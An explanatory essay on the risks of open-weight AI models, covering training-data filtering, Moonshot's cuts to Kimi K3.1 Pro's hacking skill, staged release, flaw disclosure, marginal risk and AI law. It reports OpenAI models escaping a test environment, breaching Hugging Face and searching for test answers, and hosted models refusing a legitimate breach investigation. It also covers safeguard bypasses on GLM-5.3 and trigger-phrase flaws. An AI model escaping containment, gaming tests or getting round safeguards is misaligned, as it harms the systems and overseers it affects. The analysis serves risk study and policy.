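Some developers filter the training data, because a model can't repeat what it never learned. An early case was BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. In 2023, BigCode built the code-writing model StarCoder using data from The Stack, a large collection of public code. A scanner flagged 654 files in the collection as unsafe. With the help of volunteers, BigCode withheld those files from version 1.2, which it published and used to train StarCoder.

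The files had come from public repositories, so withholding them mainly protected people who would otherwise have downloaded malware with the collection. It did little to stop attackers from finding the same code elsewhere. BigCode also warned that the scanner had probably missed some malicious code and that StarCoder might be able to write malware.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering much more thoroughly. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers searched every document for terms from a blocklist about hazardous biology. The strict filter removed any document with at least two of the terms, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage. A milder filter had a final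 step in which a small AI model read the suspicious documents and decided which to keep.

The researchers measured the effect with harmless exam questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Many are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent by chance, so the researchers used subsets that were harder to answer with such shortcuts. On the stricter format, the filtered models scored at about chance, with no loss of general ability.

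O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models whose knowledge had only been suppressed after training. But they could still use a hazardous passage if it came with the question, as it might when an agent has a search tool. Another technique, which disrupts a model's processing of a subject, reduced that problem. None of the defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

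Filtering is thus much stronger than the alternatives, but still not very strong. The 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06 percent of the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost less than $100 in rented computing, if the attacker has the right data and knows how to train a model.

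Filtered abilities may be harder to restore in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The effect grew with model size, and in their largest models, filtering set back medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would.

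Maiwald and colleagues looked for the same pattern in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use them to design medicines, and most developers publish the weights. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 percent of the training data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent.

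In one test, models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, scoring 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. Between the smallest and the largest model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version but by only 0.071 for a version trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both versions improved by about 0.23. The filter therefore limited improvement on viral proteins, as intended, without limiting it on others, although a single family of viruses accounted for much of the effect.

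Retraining on the removed data restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The 3-billion-parameter model was 20 times as large as the 150-million-parameter one, but restoring its performance took at least 30 times as much computing. The researchers think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. These tests measure skill at predicting proteins, which falls far short of the ability to make a weapon.

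*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) had found similar weaknesses in Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. After a little retraining on some viruses, the model also handled their close relatives well, but it improved much less on more distant ones. An attacker would therefore need data about viruses fairly similar to the target, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to such data as well as filtering it. Restricting access could work for new data, but most of the sequences they removed are already public.

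Filtering also takes useful knowledge away from honest scientists. To avoid this, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, steer knowledge of a sensitive subject during training into a separate module that the developer can later remove. They tested the method on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, among other subjects. Removing a module disabled the matching ability, which was harder to restore than after methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model. A developer could publish the weights without the module and let vetted laboratories use the full version on the developer's servers, but could never publish the module itself.

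### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is difficult to filter out because so much of it is ordinary programming. Moonshot AI gave unusually clear figures on this in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer has a model practise tasks and rewards good results. As this training increased, the model also became better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data and security exercises among the practice tasks. The company removed both but kept the general coding work.

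Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the programs' usual protections switched on. Each also received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older K3 solved 33.3 percent.

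| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The cuts removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. They doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker who fails against one program can often try another. Most of the improvement apparently came from training that had no obvious connection to security. A developer could remove that improvement only by making the model worse at programming.

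The comparison doesn't show what filtering could achieve from the start of training, because K3.1 Pro is built on K3 and the cuts couldn't undo what K3 had already learned. Someone could also add security training to the published model. Further training can have a large effect. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, and the score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, rose from 24.4 percent for the old model to 54.4 percent for the new one.

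Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit is relative to closed models, so it rises whenever they improve. It would have allowed the jump from 33 to 81 percent in a single release.

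### Staged release and vetted access

A developer can also release a model gradually and watch how people use it, though this works only if the developer is prepared to stop the release. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four steps, from the smallest version to the largest, and looked for misuse between steps.

Z.ai used its two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights, announced on August 14, 2026, to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model's full abilities, in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons. Z.ai published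 the weights on August 28.

The safeguards proved weak. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, so they had some interest in this result. Better safeguards would have made misuse harder for people who run the model exactly as published, though they would not have stopped a skilled attacker for long.

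Z.ai's two-week delay also gave defenders very little time. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and maintainers can't fix flaws at that rate, as the backlog from Anthropic's searches shows. The natural gap of four to seven months between closed and open models gives defenders far more time, but it mainly helps those with access to the closed models.

OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict their most capable hacking models to registered organisations for as long as they like, but the makers of an open model can restrict access only until they publish it. Z.ai acknowledged that once it published GLM-5.3, it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

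### After the download

A package registry can still do a lot after a bad release. When PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, new installations of the malware stopped, and most victims wanted a clean version as soon as they heard about the attack. A model hub can also delete its copy of a model, but that does not remove or replace the files people already have. A company may keep using an old model for years because it has tested its products with that model. AISI counts this permanence among the advantages of open weights, since no provider can change or withdraw a model that users depend on.

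Derived copies make repairs harder still. Users fine-tune a model for new tasks, compress it to run on less powerful computers, or merge it with another. By early 2025 Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models derived from its Qwen family. When a developer fixes a flaw in a software library, the maintainer of a fork can often copy the changed lines. A correction to a model's parameters seldom transfers as easily, because fine-tuning has changed those parameters. Whoever made the derived model may have to retrain it and test the result.

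The original maker can still publish a corrected version, warn users and ask hubs to remove the old one. It can also approach the companies that run models for paying customers. These companies matter most for very large models, which few people can run at home (KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB). A hosting company can replace the model for all its customers at once, monitor how they use it and close an abuser's account. An attacker with enough money can avoid these controls by renting the hardware directly.

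### Who should hear about a flaw that the maker can't fix?

If a researcher discovers that an open coding model writes insecure login pages whenever a request contains a certain phrase, the model's maker can correct the next version but may not know who is running the current one. The researcher also has to consider the hub, the hosting companies and the people behind popular derived models.

There is no standard way to reach all of them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. The systems defined flaws differently, and most recipients didn't automatically pass reports on. Someone who found a problem affecting several companies' models had to report it to each company separately.

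The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a common form, also called FLARE-AI. The person reporting a problem answers a few questions about it, and the form produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The person can then choose to send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident registries at once. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face helped to develop the form, as did CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Hugging Face's involvement is useful for open models because a hub can put a warning on a model's page even if the maker doesn't respond. Where uploaders have declared which model they started from, a hub could also notify the makers of derived copies.

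No form can reach someone who downloaded the model and never returns to its page. A public warning is therefore the only way to tell everyone about a flaw that endangers the model's users, such as the insecure login pages. An embargo could give the maker and hosting companies time to act, but it couldn't last until every copy was safe.

The case for publication is weaker when the flaw is a phrase that makes the model ignore its safeguards. People who run the model themselves gain little from learning the phrase, since they could remove the safeguards anyway. But the phrase would help people misuse the model through a hosting company, which may rely on those safeguards. It makes sense to tell the hosting companies first and give them a few weeks to add their own filters.

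### Who gains from open weights?

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the models had escaped from a closed test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

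Hugging Face's staff first tried to examine the more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading models run by other companies. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what they said would normally have taken days. This also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the strictest filters.

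The case shows that open weights can benefit defenders, who can't wait for a company to approve their account during an attack. It is weaker evidence that defenders generally need open weights. Approved access to a hosted model would have avoided the refusals, but it would still have meant sending credentials to another company. Hugging Face also has unusual expertise and plenty of hardware, and it makes its money from open models. It did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

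Attackers benefit too. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, CyberScoop reported. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Open models may appeal to these attackers because they cost less to use. By AISI's figures, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model achieved less.

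An organisation that follows good practice and can run its own models is therefore likely to gain from open weights. The harm falls mostly on organisations that update slowly and have no security staff. They gain little from a model that can find flaws, because they often can't install fixes for flaws that others have already found.

### Marginal risk

To judge a release, it isn't enough to ask whether someone could misuse the model, because people misuse search engines and ordinary software as well. Marginal risk is the harm that the release adds to what would have happened anyway:

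marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this measure in 2024. They found that most studies of open models at the time hadn't compared the models with existing tools, and so couldn't show that release would make things worse.

How much risk K3.1 Pro adds depends on which models it is compared with. It adds little for an attacker who already has DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test. Moonshot also compared it with closed models, but this understates the risk because closed models can refuse requests and their makers can ban users. The comparison should count only the ability an attacker can actually use. The illegally resold access that the British centre described suggests that some attackers do get access to hosted models, which makes the added risk of an open one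 smaller but not zero.

Judging one release at a time can also hide a large change. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly better than the last open one, while a series of such releases makes a rare skill common. A developer that applied the measure honestly would have to consider how its release affects what its competitors feel free to publish.

Test scores can also exaggerate danger. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent when CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit. But the model didn't run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. On Moonshot's test, which requires that result but provides a hint, K3 succeeded a third of the time. K3.1 Pro's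 score of 81 percent therefore shows a big improvement over K3, but it doesn't mean that the model could break into four out of five real systems.

### The law on open models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their makers since August 2026. Every maker must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. Open models are exempt from these documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share them and the maker publishes the parameters and basic information about the design. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because large companies that sell access to it need separate permission.

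The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add smaller models. A common estimate of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters at a time, so a model like it would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. Its maker then has to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

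Some of these duties fit open models poorly. The maker can test before release, but it may never hear of an incident involving a private copy. The Commission can require a maker to withdraw or recall a model, which would remove it from hubs but not from people's computers. Most people who publish derived copies have few duties of their own. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new maker only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

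The new American state laws apply to open models only when a very large developer makes them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights, and it treats a model as deployed once other people can use, modify or copy it. But it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A model like GLM-5.3 would have to be trained on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach that. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day also applies to large developers and will require independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A university or a small company could publish a hazardous biological model without being covered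 by any of these three laws.

Many of the leading open models come from China. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. If the final rules cover published weights, Chinese developers may have to remove much more hacking ability than Moonshot did, or stop publishing their strongest models.
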